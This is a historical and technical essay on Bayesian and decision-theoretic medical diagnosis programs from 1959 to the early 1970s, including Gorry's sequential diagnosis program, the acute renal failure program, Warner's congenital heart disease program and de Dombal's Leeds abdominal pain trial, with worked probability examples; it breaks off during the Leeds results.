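# Bayesian and decision-theoretic diagnostic systems, 1960s to 1990s, and how far expert-supplied probabilities limited their adoption

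## What a Bayesian diagnostic program computes and which numbers it needs

A Bayesian diagnostic program calculates how probable each of several diseases is, given what a doctor has found in a patient. From the 1960s to the 1990s, researchers built such programs for problems including kidney failure, abdominal pain, lymph-node disease and injuries. The more ambitious ones also handled sequential diagnosis, in which each result determines whether to test further, what to test next, or whether to stop and act. Several programs matched specialists in trials, but few came into routine use.

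Robert Ledley, who had trained as a dentist and a physicist, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, published the proposal behind all of these programs in *Science* in July 1959. The subtitle of their article, *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), names three tools: symbolic logic, probability and "value theory". Logic rules out the diseases that are inconsistent with the findings, probability weighs those that remain, and value theory (later writers prefer the word utility) helps to choose the treatment. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a 1999 commentary, ranks the article as the most important in the field published before 1960. Computers around 1959 ran jobs in batches, with no exchange between user and machine, so a program could not yet ask for one finding at a time.

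### Bayes' theorem with three diseases and two findings

The calculation needs prior probabilities and conditional probabilities. A prior probability is the probability of a disease before the findings in question are known. A conditional probability here is usually the probability of a finding given that the patient has a certain disease. The program stores both in its probability table.

Take a patient with a sore throat, and suppose that only three diseases could be responsible: a viral infection, strep throat (which is bacterial) and mononucleosis. The doctor finds a fever and swollen glands at the back of the neck. Bayes' theorem turns the table around, from the probability of the findings given the disease to the probability of the disease given the findings:

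P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(findings)

For each disease, the program multiplies the prior by the two conditional probabilities. It then divides each product by the sum of all three products, so that the results add up to 1. The figures here are illustrative.

| Disease | Prior | Fever, given the disease | Swollen glands, given the disease | Product | Probability after both findings |
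| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viral infection | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.33 |
| Strep throat | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.20 |
| Mononucleosis | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.028 | 0.47 |

Mononucleosis starts as the least likely of the three diseases and ends as the most likely, with a probability slightly below 0.5. The program can also take the findings one at a time. After the fever alone, the probabilities are 0.56 for a viral infection, 0.33 for strep throat and 0.11 for mononucleosis, and the swollen glands then cause most of the change. Negative findings change the probabilities too. If the glands were normal, the program would use the probability of normal glands in each disease (0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, in the same order), and the probability of mononucleosis would fall to 0.04.

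A Bayesian diagnostic program stores the probability of a finding given a disease, although the doctor wants the reverse, partly because people find the first kind easier to judge. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) gives another reason, drawn from the decision analyst Max Henrion, which is that the first kind is more stable. How often mononucleosis produces swollen glands is a property of the disease, while the chance that a patient with swollen glands has mononucleosis depends on which diseases are going around. Suppose the same patient walks into a student clinic where mononucleosis causes 15 per cent of sore throats and viruses cause 70 per cent. The conditional probabilities stay the same, but the new priors raise the probability of mononucleosis from 0.47 to 0.74.

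### Two assumptions and the size of the table

The multiplication above is valid only under two assumptions. The model that makes both is called simple Bayes, and Heckerman and his co-authors credit it to Ledley and Lusted.

One assumption is that the patient has exactly one of the diseases on the list, which rules out having two at once or having one that nobody thought to include. This is harmless in some fields, such as lymph node pathology. Two lymph node diseases almost always appear in different nodes or in different regions of the same node, so a pathologist looking at one region can treat them as alternatives. The assumption is much less safe in general medicine, where an elderly patient may well have both heart failure and diabetes.

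The other assumption is conditional independence, which means that among patients with a given disease, the presence of one finding doesn't change the probability of another. Among patients with mononucleosis, for example, those with a fever are assumed to be no more likely to have swollen glands than those without. Fever and swollen glands still tend to occur together among patients at large, because mononucleosis produces both.

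Conditional independence keeps the table small. With 60 diseases and 100 findings, each either present or absent, simple Bayes needs 6,000 conditional probabilities, one for each pair of a disease and a finding, plus 60 priors. These are roughly the dimensions of Pathfinder, a 1980s program for diagnosing lymph-node disease. An expert who supplied one number a minute would need about 100 hours to supply them all.

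Without the assumption, the program needs a probability for every possible pattern of findings in every disease. A hundred yes/no findings form 2^100 patterns. The probabilities within each disease add up to 1, so the last follows from the others, and 60 diseases require 60 × (2^100 − 1) numbers, or about 8 × 10^31. No expert could supply them, and no archive of patients could either, because almost none of those patterns has ever occurred in anyone. In the sore throat example, dropping the assumption raises the count only from 6 to 9 with two findings, but would raise it from 30 to 3,069 with ten.

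Without the other assumption, any combination of the 60 diseases may be present, and the table needs 2^60 entries, one for each combination, instead of 60.

### What a false assumption of independence does

The odds form of Bayes' theorem starts with the odds of a disease, which are 1:9 if its probability is 0.10. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

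Suppose the prior odds of a disease are 1:9 and the doctor enters two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. If the findings are independent both when the disease is present and when it is absent, the odds become 1 × 6 × 6 to 9, or 36:9, a probability of 0.80. But if the two entries are different names for the same finding, such as "tender when pressed" and "winces when pressed", the correct odds are 6:9, a probability of 0.40. The program still reports 0.80 because it counts the same evidence twice. Entering the finding under a third name would raise the figure to 0.96.

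Real findings seldom overlap so completely. If the second finding still had a likelihood ratio of 2 once the first was known, the right answer would be 0.57, and 0.80 would still be much too high. Heckerman and his co-authors give an example of partial overlap from lymph nodes, where, given certain diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the channels between them are partly or wholly destroyed. A program that treats the two findings as independent evidence becomes overconfident and poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities no longer match observed frequencies.

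Adding findings can make a simple-Bayes program less accurate. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) cites a 1978 study by Fryback in which such a program's accuracy deteriorated significantly as the number of findings grew. Fryback's group traced the loss to violations of the program's assumption of conditional independence. Norusis and Jacquez had shown in 1975 that this assumption could be unrealistic even for a small set of findings.

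### Belief networks

A belief network, or Bayesian network, is the usual compromise between simple Bayes and the impossibly large full table. It is a graph of variables whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which. Each variable has a small table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it, and a missing arrow represents an assumption of independence. In a standard example, which Heckerman takes from Kim and Pearl, a neighbour telephones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. A burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm, the alarm may prompt the call, and an earthquake may be reported on the radio. A full table for these five yes/no variables needs 31 numbers, while the network needs 10. With the numbers in the example, an alarm alone makes a burglary 69 per cent probable. If Mr Holmes also learns for certain that there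 was an earthquake, the probability drops below 1 per cent, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

Simple Bayes is itself a belief network, with one arrow from the disease to each finding and no others. The builder can then add arrows only where the dependence matters, since each one requires more probabilities. If one yes/no finding depends on one other as well as on the disease, the program needs two probabilities per disease for it instead of one, so a single extra arrow in a network with 60 diseases adds 60 numbers. A finding that depends on five others needs 32 per disease. According to Heckerman, the method is practical because people can say whether two things are independent much more easily than they can assign probabilities. The expert draws the graph before supplying any probabilities.

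### Utilities and the choice of an action

To recommend what to do, the program needs utilities as well as probabilities. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. One way to set the scale is to give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. An outcome then has a utility of 0.7 if the patient would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. With 60 diseases and 60 possible diagnoses, the program needs 3,600 utilities, one for each combination of the patient's actual disease and the doctor's diagnosis.

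The program chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Heckerman and colleagues describe a patient who has mononucleosis with probability 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, with probability 0.1. The doctor can treat for Hodgkin's now, which is gruelling, or wait for clearer signs, which lowers the chance of survival if the patient has the cancer. Illustrative utilities might be 0.8 for Hodgkin's treated now, 0.2 for Hodgkin's left to wait, 1 for mononucleosis left alone and 0.7 for mononucleosis treated as cancer. Treating now has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.71, and waiting has 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, so this patient should wait. A second patient dreads the treatment less and rates needless treatment at 0.95, which raises the expected utility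 of treating now to 0.935 and makes it the better choice. The probabilities are the same for both patients, so the recommendations differ only because the patients' preferences do, and no expert can set those preferences once for everybody.

A program can use the same arithmetic to choose the next test. A test is worth doing if its value of information, the expected gain from knowing the result before acting, exceeds its cost. With 20 tests left, there are already more than a million possible plans, too many to work through, so many programs use myopic test selection, which chooses the next test as if it were the last one before the diagnosis.

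Normative systems reason by the rules of probability and expected utility instead of imitating how experts reason. They were attractive because experts make mistakes when combining evidence. Physicians often forget the prior probability, for example, and a program that copies their reasoning will copy the mistake. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti also gave a theoretical reason to follow the rules of probability, by showing that anyone whose degrees of belief break them would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A normative system combines the numbers in its table correctly, but that doesn't guarantee that the numbers themselves are right.

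### The explanation under test

The numbers can come from patient records, by counting how many people with a disease had a given finding, or from elicitation, which means questioning an expert to get probabilities or utilities. Elicitation makes sense only if a probability can be a degree of belief as well as a frequency, and the builders of normative systems held that it can. Heckerman wrote that there is usually no alternative to experts for most of the probabilities. Counting would take too long and cost too much, and published studies often define their findings differently than the program does.

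The usual account of why these programs did not spread is based on that dependence on experts. Nori, Daswani and colleagues give a recent version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper from Microsoft AI. They credit the older normative systems with expert-level sequential diagnosis in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. They write that the practical difficulty of engineering such systems hindered widespread adoption, in particular the need for "detailed, expert-curated data" on how findings and diseases are related. Eric Horvitz, a co-author, helped build Pathfinder and later worked on the trauma system, so the claim comes partly from someone who developed these systems.

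The claim that expert-supplied probabilities limited adoption is a version of what AI researchers call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the idea that the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts and into a program is what limits such programs. It implies both that the probabilities were hard to get and that this is what kept the programs out of hospitals. The first could be true without the second. If both are true, programs whose builders could get the numbers easily, or already had them, should have been easier to get adopted.

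An older and longer list of difficulties comes from Edward Shortliffe, who in the 1970s developed MYCIN, a program for bacterial infections that did without formal probabilities. In his foreword to Heckerman's book, Shortliffe recalled that early researchers in medical AI had considered probability theory, and even tried it, but tended to abandon it for four reasons:

1. Programs were inaccurate because their builders saw a practical need to assume conditional independence.
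2. Large numbers of conditional probabilities were difficult to assess.
3. Once someone had gathered the numbers, it was hard to keep track of how they hung together when modifying or updating them.
4. A rigorous calculation would have taken too much computing.

Assuming independence reduces the labour of assessment from 60 × (2^100 − 1) numbers to 6,000, but it introduces inaccuracy. Updating the numbers later takes further work. Even under simple Bayes, adding a disease requires 100 new conditional probabilities and revised priors, and in a table without independence, adding a single finding doubles the number of patterns. Belief networks did not remove the computing problem either. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow out of all proportion to the size of the network, although many particular networks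 are manageable.

Only the second and third items on Shortliffe's list concern the labour of filling and maintaining the table. Shortliffe was explaining why researchers chose other methods when writing a program, whereas Nori and colleagues address the adoption of programs that researchers had already built on probabilities and shown to work.

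## Gorry's sequential diagnosis program and acute renal failure, 1967 to 1973

The Bayesian programs of the early 1960s took all of a patient's findings at once and returned a list of probabilities, so every test had to be done beforehand, whether or not it turned out to matter. Gorry's (1967) MIT doctoral thesis under Joseph Weizenbaum, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, described a program that asked for tests one at a time and stopped when no further test seemed worth its cost. It ran on MIT's time-sharing system, so a user could enter a finding at a terminal and get a reply in the same session, which the batch computers of 1959 had not allowed.

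G. Octo Barnett, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, had obtained the medical data for the thesis, and he and Gorry published two papers on the program the following year. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) divided the program into an information structure, an inference function and a test-selection function.

### How the program chose a test

The information structure contained a prior probability for each disease, the conditional probabilities of the findings relevant to that disease, and a cost for each test. A separate matrix gave the cost of every possible misdiagnosis, in the same units as the cost of a test. The rest of the program had no medical content, so Gorry could move it to another field by loading different data. He thought it might also find faults in machines or errors in computer programs.

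The inference function applied Bayes' theorem to each new finding, but departed from simple Bayes in two ways. First, a user could define a relationship between findings in a particular disease, such as a rash appearing two days after a fever, and give the whole pattern a single probability. Second, the program sorted the findings into groups, each of which a single disease could explain. Without this step, a sprain would have ruled out tuberculosis if the table had no entry for a sore ankle under that disease, because the program treated missing probabilities as zero. The program worked first on the group that pointed to the most serious disease, then on the remaining findings. This made some allowance for patients with two diseases, and Gorry tried it on an invented example with six diseases and fifteen findings.

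The test-selection function was the new part. One cycle went like this:

1. The user enters a finding, and the program revises the probability of each disease.
2. The program calculates the expected loss of stopping now. For each diagnosis it could give, it multiplies the cost of every possible error by the probability of that error and adds the results. The diagnosis with the lowest total is the best one available.
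3. For each relevant test, the program works out how probable each result is, what the disease probabilities would become after it, and how large the expected loss of the best diagnosis would then be.
4. It averages those losses, weighting each by the probability of the result, and adds the cost of the test.
5. If the cheapest test by this reckoning beats stopping, the program asks for it, and the cycle starts again with the result. Otherwise the program gives its diagnosis.

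If L stands for the expected loss of the best diagnosis, the rule is:

net value of a test = L(now) − Σ P(result) × L(after that result) − cost of the test

Suppose a patient has a treatable disease with probability 0.2. Missing the disease carries a loss of 100, and treating a patient who doesn't have it carries a loss of 10. Without a test, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and treating has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so treating is better. Testing adds a loss of 2. The test is positive in 90 per cent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 80 per cent of those without it (its specificity).

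| Result | Probability of the result | Probability of disease afterwards | Better choice | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.34 | 0.53 | Treat | 4.7 |
| Negative | 0.66 | 0.03 | Withhold treatment | 3.0 |

The two losses, weighted by the probabilities of the results, average 3.6. The test lowers the expected loss by 4.4 and costs 2, so its net value is 2.4 and the program selects it. All of the gain comes from the negative result, because only a negative result changes the doctor's decision.

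This myopic rule can miss a worthwhile sequence of tests. Suppose the test comes back positive and the doctor can repeat it, with errors independent of the first test's. One repeat alone is worth nothing, since treatment would still be the better choice even if the result were negative. Two negative repeats, however, would make it better to withhold treatment. If each repeat cost 1, the best plan would be to repeat the test once and, if the result was negative, repeat it again, for a net value of about 1.05. A myopic program would miss this plan because it evaluates the first repeat by itself.

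Gorry accepted this weakness because planning ahead takes so much work. With ten yes/no tests, there are 967,680 possible situations after five steps. He let the user set how far ahead the program looked and how improbable a disease had to be before the program ignored the tests for it. In the diagnostic experiments, he set the program to look only one step ahead. Pathfinder later also looked only one step ahead when choosing its tests.

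### Bone tumours and congenital heart disease

Gorry didn't have to elicit any probabilities for these experiments. Gwilym Lodwick of the University of Missouri supplied a probability table for nine types of bone tumour, based on both statistics and long experience of the disease. Homer Warner supplied one for congenital heart disease, taken mostly from patient records. Both also supplied case histories with definitive diagnoses, which came from a pathologist for the tumours and from follow-up, such as catheterisation or autopsy, for the heart disease.

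Gorry first entered all the findings in each case, then started again with a few initial findings and let the program prompt for the rest.

| | Bone tumours | Congenital heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseases in the table | 9 | 35, including "normal" |
| Findings in the table | 53 | 57 |
| Patients | 12 | 9 |
| Tests per patient, all findings entered | 30 | 33 |
| Tests per patient, sequential diagnosis | 16.7 | 12.8 |
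| Most probable disease correct, all findings entered | 10 of 12 | 3 of 9 |
| Most probable disease correct, sequential diagnosis | 10 of 12 | 3 of 9 |

The counts for sequential diagnosis include the initial tests, seven for each heart patient and an average of 9.4 for each tumour patient. The program needed a little over half the tests for the tumour patients and fewer than two-fifths for the heart patients. It reached the same leading diagnosis as before in all 21 patients, although the average probability of its final choice for the tumour patients fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.80.

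For the tumours this saving had little practical value, as Gorry acknowledged. Nearly all the "tests" were features to look for on an X-ray, and checking an existing X-ray for another feature took almost no extra effort. The heart tests included electrocardiograms and X-rays as well as physical signs, so the savings could matter more there. But the accuracy was poor, with three correct diagnoses out of nine, and since the full set of findings did no better, the test selection can't be the cause. The program calculated the same probabilities for these patients as Warner's program had. Gorry rated Warner's program as equal to an experienced physician, so the nine cases may have been unusually hard.

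The trials used placeholder costs of 1 for every test and 100,000 for every misdiagnosis, a figure Gorry called arbitrary. At these costs, a test was worth doing if it lowered the chance of error by more than one in 100,000. The program therefore stopped only when no single test under consideration had a realistic chance of changing the leading diagnosis. This is why it stopped testing one tumour patient while the second most likely diagnosis still had a probability of 0.26.

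Looking more than one test ahead could hardly have made the program more accurate in these patients, because even running every test led to the same leading diagnoses. It might have reduced the number of tests needed, but for the heart patients, Gorry found that it took too much computing to be practical. With 20 yes/no tests available, looking one test ahead meant calculating 40 sets of probabilities for up to 35 diseases, and looking two ahead would have added another 1,520 sets.

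Gorry also tried a shortcut in which the program set aside any test that was not worth its cost at one point in the session and returned to it only when no other tests were left. In the heart cases, this cut the number of situations the program examined per patient from 350 to 208, but raised the average number of tests from 5.8 to 7. In one of the tumour cases, it turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. He compared the shortcut to a diagnostician who forms an early view and gives it up reluctantly.

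The program's myopia was clearer when Gorry set the loss for missing one tumour type at 100 times the loss for missing any other. The program diagnosed that type in all seven simulated patients he gave it, including one in whom another tumour had a probability of 0.91, and it stopped after only a few tests. A series of tests might have ruled out the dangerous tumour, but the program didn't begin one because no single test would have reduced the expected loss by much.

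Both 1968 papers were about the heart, though writers often cite them for kidney disease. The abstract of *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) names congenital heart disease, and Heckerman and his co-authors described the program the same way. The other paper, *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, used 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms, according to a commentary of the same title by Borst (1999). Warner's heart table has the same dimensions.

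Borst also reanalysed the published results and found that the program did much worse on rare diseases. It gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.26 for diseases with ten or fewer cases in the paper, compared with 0.69 for diseases with more than ten. Borst suggested that the table might be better for common diseases, and that more cases would improve it. Part of the gap would remain even with a perfect table, since a rare disease starts with a low prior and needs stronger evidence to overcome it.

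Gorry and Barnett singled out the costs as hard to obtain. Borst quotes them as writing that putting the costs on a common scale was "undoubtedly extremely difficult in any actual problem area". They had taken existing probabilities from Lodwick and Warner, but for the later kidney work the researchers had to get both probabilities and costs from experts.

### Acute renal failure

Acute renal failure is a sudden loss of kidney function. It has many possible causes, and the right treatment for one can be useless or harmful for another. Some of the tests that tell the causes apart are themselves risky, so the problem suited a program that weighs the value of a test against its risks. William Schwartz and Jerome Kassirer, two physicians at the Tufts-New England Medical Center, joined Gorry to work on it. The two physicians had already written a program that followed an expert's steps in assessing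 disorders of the body's acid-base balance.

Betaque and Gorry published the first version in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* (1971). Experts supplied both the likelihoods and the preferences by subjective judgement, and the program made the same decisions as expert clinicians in about 90 per cent of the cases tried. The program's calculations could therefore reproduce expert choices from expert estimates, but the 90 per cent figure doesn't measure whether patients would have done better, because an error shared by all the experts would have counted as a success.

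Gorry, Kassirer, Alvin Essig and Schwartz described a fuller version in 1973. Slides from a later Harvard-MIT Division of Health Sciences and Technology course, *Simple Probabilistic Reasoning*, reproduce part of their table. The program covered 14 diseases, on the assumption that the patient had exactly one of them. Its 27 possible questions were about the patient's history, examination and laboratory results. It could recommend three invasive tests: a kidney biopsy, an X-ray of the urinary tract with dye passed up from below, and an X-ray of the kidney's arteries through a catheter in the groin. Its eight treatments included steroids, antibiotics, intravenous fluids, surgery for an obstruction and conservative therapy.

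One question was how much protein the urine contained. These are the probabilities of four of the 14 diseases before and after a finding of heavy proteinuria (3+ to 4+ on the usual scale). The last column follows from the full table by Bayes' theorem.

| Disease | Prior | Heavy proteinuria, given the disease | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional failure (too little blood reaches a sound kidney) | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
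| Acute tubular necrosis (damage to the kidney's tubules) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Acute glomerulonephritis (inflammation of the kidney's filters) | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Renal vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels) | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.21 |

A single urine test can almost rule out the most common cause of acute renal failure. Questions carried no risk, so the program assigned them no penalty, but it was still designed to ask as few as possible. It chose questions by how much uncertainty they were likely to remove, measured as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 for two equally probable diseases, 0.47 when the odds are 9 to 1, and 0 when the diagnosis is certain.

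The program used utilities to evaluate invasive tests and treatments. It assigned 5,000 to a patient who improved, −2,500 to one who stayed the same and −5,000 to one who got worse. For each treatment, the table gave the probability of each outcome in each disease. With steroids, a patient with acute tubular necrosis had a 0.60 chance of improving, a 0.20 chance of staying the same and a 0.20 chance of getting worse, for an expected utility of 1,500. In functional failure, the chances were 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, and the expected utility was −3,625. The program averaged a treatment's expected utilities across the diseases, weighting each by its current probability, and subtracted a penalty for any invasive test performed. The penalty for the arterial X-ray was 500 or 800, depending on the disease. The X-ray had an 85 per cent chance of showing a clot if the patient had renal infarction, but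 no more than a 3 per cent chance in 12 of the other 13 diseases, so it seldom justified its penalty unless a clot was already a serious possibility.

According to the slides, there were about 10^60 possible sequences of questions, tests and treatments. About 10^30 remained even if each action was allowed only once and all questions came before tests and all tests before treatments, so this program was myopic too.

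The probabilities in the table look more like an expert's round-number estimates than figures calculated from patient records. The three for proteinuria in functional failure are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.001, which add up to slightly more than 1. The 0.001 looks like a stand-in for "practically never", entered so that one odd result could not permanently rule out the disease. Four diseases have the same three probabilities for response to steroids (0.05, 0.05 and 0.90).

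Estimating the probabilities was a moderate amount of work. If the average question had three possible answers, the questions needed about 1,100 conditional probabilities, and the treatments needed another 336. With the priors and the figures for the invasive tests, the total comes to roughly 1,500 numbers. An expert who estimated one a minute would finish in about 25 hours. Careful thought about each number could multiply that time several times, but a research group with two physicians could still manage it.

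### Gorry's change of mind

At first the group both built the method into a program and recommended it to doctors. In a companion article, *Decision analysis and clinical judgment* (1973), Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues argued that decision analysis offered clinicians useful new strategies for complex cases. By the time it appeared, Gorry and his colleagues were already looking for an alternative. In the summer of 1973 they held a week-long conference with computer scientists from MIT, including Marvin Minsky, director of its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and left with plans for a different kind of program.

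Gorry gave his reasons the following March in a funding application, *Computer Laboratory for Clinical Decision-Making* (1974). He still called decision analysis very powerful for balancing risks against benefits, but no longer thought it could be the framework for a whole system. One of his objections was that experts describe diseases in medical terms, and turning those descriptions into something the program could use was "time-consuming and error-prone". He also complained that an expert who knew a good procedure for some situation could not enter it directly. Somebody had to rewrite the code or adjust the numbers until the program happened to do the right thing. Finally, the program's knowledge was "basically a mass of numbers", so even an expert would struggle to understand an explanation of its advice, and an ordinary user would find it harder still.

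The first objection partly supports the view that eliciting probabilities was the main obstacle. But Gorry objected mainly to numbers as a way of expressing medical knowledge, and less to how many were needed. A faster way of collecting them would not have answered his other two points. He was equally critical of flow charts, which contained no probabilities. He wrote that neither kind of program could yet handle diseases that change over time, several diseases in one patient, or the many individual circumstances that affect treatment. Gorry was applying for research money, which gave him a motive to stress the limits of earlier methods, although the earlier method was largely his own.

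Gorry now believed the main obstacle was the lack of a good theory of how clinicians think. His group began with "taking the present illness", the first conversation in which a doctor finds out what is wrong. They tape-recorded physicians reasoning aloud, questioned them about their approach, and had them criticise early versions of a simulation. This work became the Present Illness Program. At least at first, it left out risks and benefits, which had been the main subject of the kidney program.

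By early 1974, a rudimentary version of the new simulation was running. In his application, Gorry described the group's history up to then, including its papers, earlier research grant and five graduate students, but mentioned no hospital where doctors used the kidney program on their patients.

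## Probabilities counted from patient records in Utah and Leeds

Homer Warner, the physician who supplied the heart table for Gorry's trials, and Tim de Dombal, a surgeon in Leeds, took most of their probabilities from patient records instead of from experts. If the labour of questioning experts kept Bayesian programs out of hospitals, hospitals should have adopted these two men's programs more readily.

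### Congenital heart disease in Salt Lake City

Warner's laboratory at the Latter-day Saints Hospital in Salt Lake City examined patients with suspected congenital heart disease. The field suited a first attempt because catheterisation or surgery could later show whether a diagnosis was right. In *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), Warner, Toronto and colleagues tabulated 33 priors and 1,650 conditional probabilities, covering 33 diagnoses (one of them "normal") and 50 findings. They drew the numbers from published studies and from 1,035 patients referred to the laboratory. For rare defects without adequate statistics, they estimated the probabilities from the defect's effects on the heart and circulation.

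Much of the table can't have come from counting the laboratory's own patients. Ebstein's anomaly, a malformation of one heart valve, has a prior of 0.001, or about one patient in 1,035, yet the table gives patients with the anomaly a 0.80 chance of being breathless. Aortic valvular stenosis and subaortic stenosis, which are narrowings at slightly different places, have identical probabilities for each of the first 18 findings, which counting would hardly ever produce. Toronto, Veasy and Warner reported in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1963) that the table drew on only 452 laboratory cases, and they acknowledged that it was partly a model of their own ideas about diagnosis.

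The group took some care over conditional independence. For example, clubbed fingertips occurred in the same patients as severe cyanosis (a blue colour caused by lack of oxygen), so they listed the two as a single finding.

For the 1963 evaluation, three physicians examined 74 patients, though not every physician saw every patient. Each physician recorded his findings and gave a probability to every diagnosis he considered possible. The program then used the same findings. "Listed" in the table below means that the correct diagnosis received a probability of at least 0.01.

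| Physician | Patients examined | Correct diagnosis listed: physician | Correct diagnosis listed: program | Average probability of correct diagnosis: physician | Average probability of correct diagnosis: program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced children's cardiologist | 56 | 95% | 89% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Clinical physiologist | 72 | 96% | 93% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Third-year resident | 74 | 76% | 88% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

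The program was about as good as the person examining the patient. It correctly made some diagnoses that the resident had missed, but it gave the right answer a much lower probability when it used the resident's findings instead of the cardiologist's. Better probabilities could not have made up for a murmur that the resident misheard. A year later, in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) judged the program as accurate as an experienced specialist.

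The priors went out of date quickly, even in the laboratory that had produced them. The table put the share of normal patients at 10 per cent, but they accounted for 32 per cent of the examinations in the 1963 series. Atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, accounted for 18 per cent instead of the expected 8. Toronto and his co-authors found that the program's probability for this defect averaged only 14 per cent across the series, so the program was underdiagnosing it.

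Basing more of the table on counts required many more patients. In *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Reale, Maccacaro and colleagues (1968) gathered data on 1,184 patients whose diagnoses had all been confirmed by catheterisation, operation or autopsy.

### Warner's sequential program of 1972

Warner then returned to using estimated probabilities, this time for a much larger table. *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* (Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens, 1972) describes a program that questioned patients at a terminal as they were being admitted to a large general hospital. The program covered 134 diseases and 320 yes/no questions, so a full table has 42,880 conditional probabilities. The three authors estimated the probabilities themselves.

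The questioning went like this:

1. The program gives every disease the same probability and asks a set of five key questions about one part of the body or one function. There are ten such sets.
2. It applies Bayes' theorem to each "yes" and picks out the two most probable diseases.
3. It asks five more questions. Two of them are the questions to which a patient with one of the leading diseases is most likely to say "yes" compared with the average patient. The other three are those that best separate the two leading diseases.
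4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until one disease passes 0.90, or until no remaining question has a likelihood ratio of at least 1.2 between the two leading diseases. It then notes any disease that is probable enough and starts again with the next set of key questions.

Starting again each time allowed the program to find several diseases in one patient, but it also meant that rare and common diseases were treated as equally probable at the start of each round. The program had no costs or utilities, so it chose questions only by how well they discriminated between diseases.

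About 30 patients a day used the program, and the average patient finished in under ten minutes at a cost of less than a dollar. The researchers intended to replace their guesses gradually. Ten consultants had agreed to revise the table, and the computer stored each patient's answers with the discharge diagnosis so that it could count how many patients with a given disease had answered "yes" to each question. At 30 patients a day, a year would yield about 11,000 patients, an average of about 80 per disease, though they would not have been evenly spread.

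Warner and colleagues called the program's performance very encouraging but thought it too early to be certain of its role in medicine. They had used a program with more than 40,000 estimated probabilities on ordinary admissions, which is evidence against the idea that a table of that size was too laborious to build. The Leeds group directly tested the separate question of whether such estimates were good.

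### Acute abdominal pain in Leeds

De Dombal's group chose acute abdominal pain because it was common, hard to diagnose and usually due to one of a few causes. The program distinguished seven diagnoses: appendicitis, diverticular disease, perforated ulcer, gallbladder inflammation, small-bowel obstruction, pancreatitis and "non-specific abdominal pain". The last mostly meant that no cause was found and the patient recovered without an operation. A surgeon who mistakes appendicitis for non-specific pain risks letting the appendix burst, while the opposite mistake leads to a needless operation.

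The program applied simple Bayes to symptoms and physical signs, using probabilities from a survey of real patients. Before choosing which findings to use, the group checked how consistently clinicians interpreted each one. They dropped those that clinicians interpreted inconsistently and defined the rest precisely, as Hasman recounts in a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. The doctor filled in a structured form in plain English, and a research assistant entered it into the computer, which printed the probabilities.

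Counting probabilities for uncommon diseases requires many patients. In the first Leeds trial, only 4 of 304 patients had diverticular disease. At that rate, a survey would need 7,600 consecutive patients to find 100 with the disease, and a frequency counted from 100 patients can still have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Counting probabilities from patient records does not make the findings independent either. Herzig (1976), in *A Study of Bayesian Inference in Medical Diagnosis*, simulated patients with six possible diseases and made pairs of findings increasingly dependent on each other. As the dependence grew, a program that still assumed independence made markedly fewer correct diagnoses. But Herzig noted that programs of this kind had classified more than 70 per cent of real patients correctly even though the assumption did not hold.

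The first trial ran from January to December 1971 in the professorial surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. It included patients admitted as emergencies with abdominal pain that had begun within the past week. A registrar (a surgeon in training, senior to the house surgeon) recorded findings on first seeing each patient. The group entered these into the program and did not show its answer to the clinical team. In most cases an operation later settled the diagnosis.

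| Source of the diagnosis | Patients | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House surgeon | 266 | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 304 | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 304 | 79.6% |
| Program | 304 | 91.8% |

The program made 25 errors and the senior clinicians made 62. Ten of the program's errors were unavoidable, because eight patients had a condition that was not in the table and the doctors could not agree on the findings in the other two cases. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior clinicians recognised 75 cases and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 such patients.

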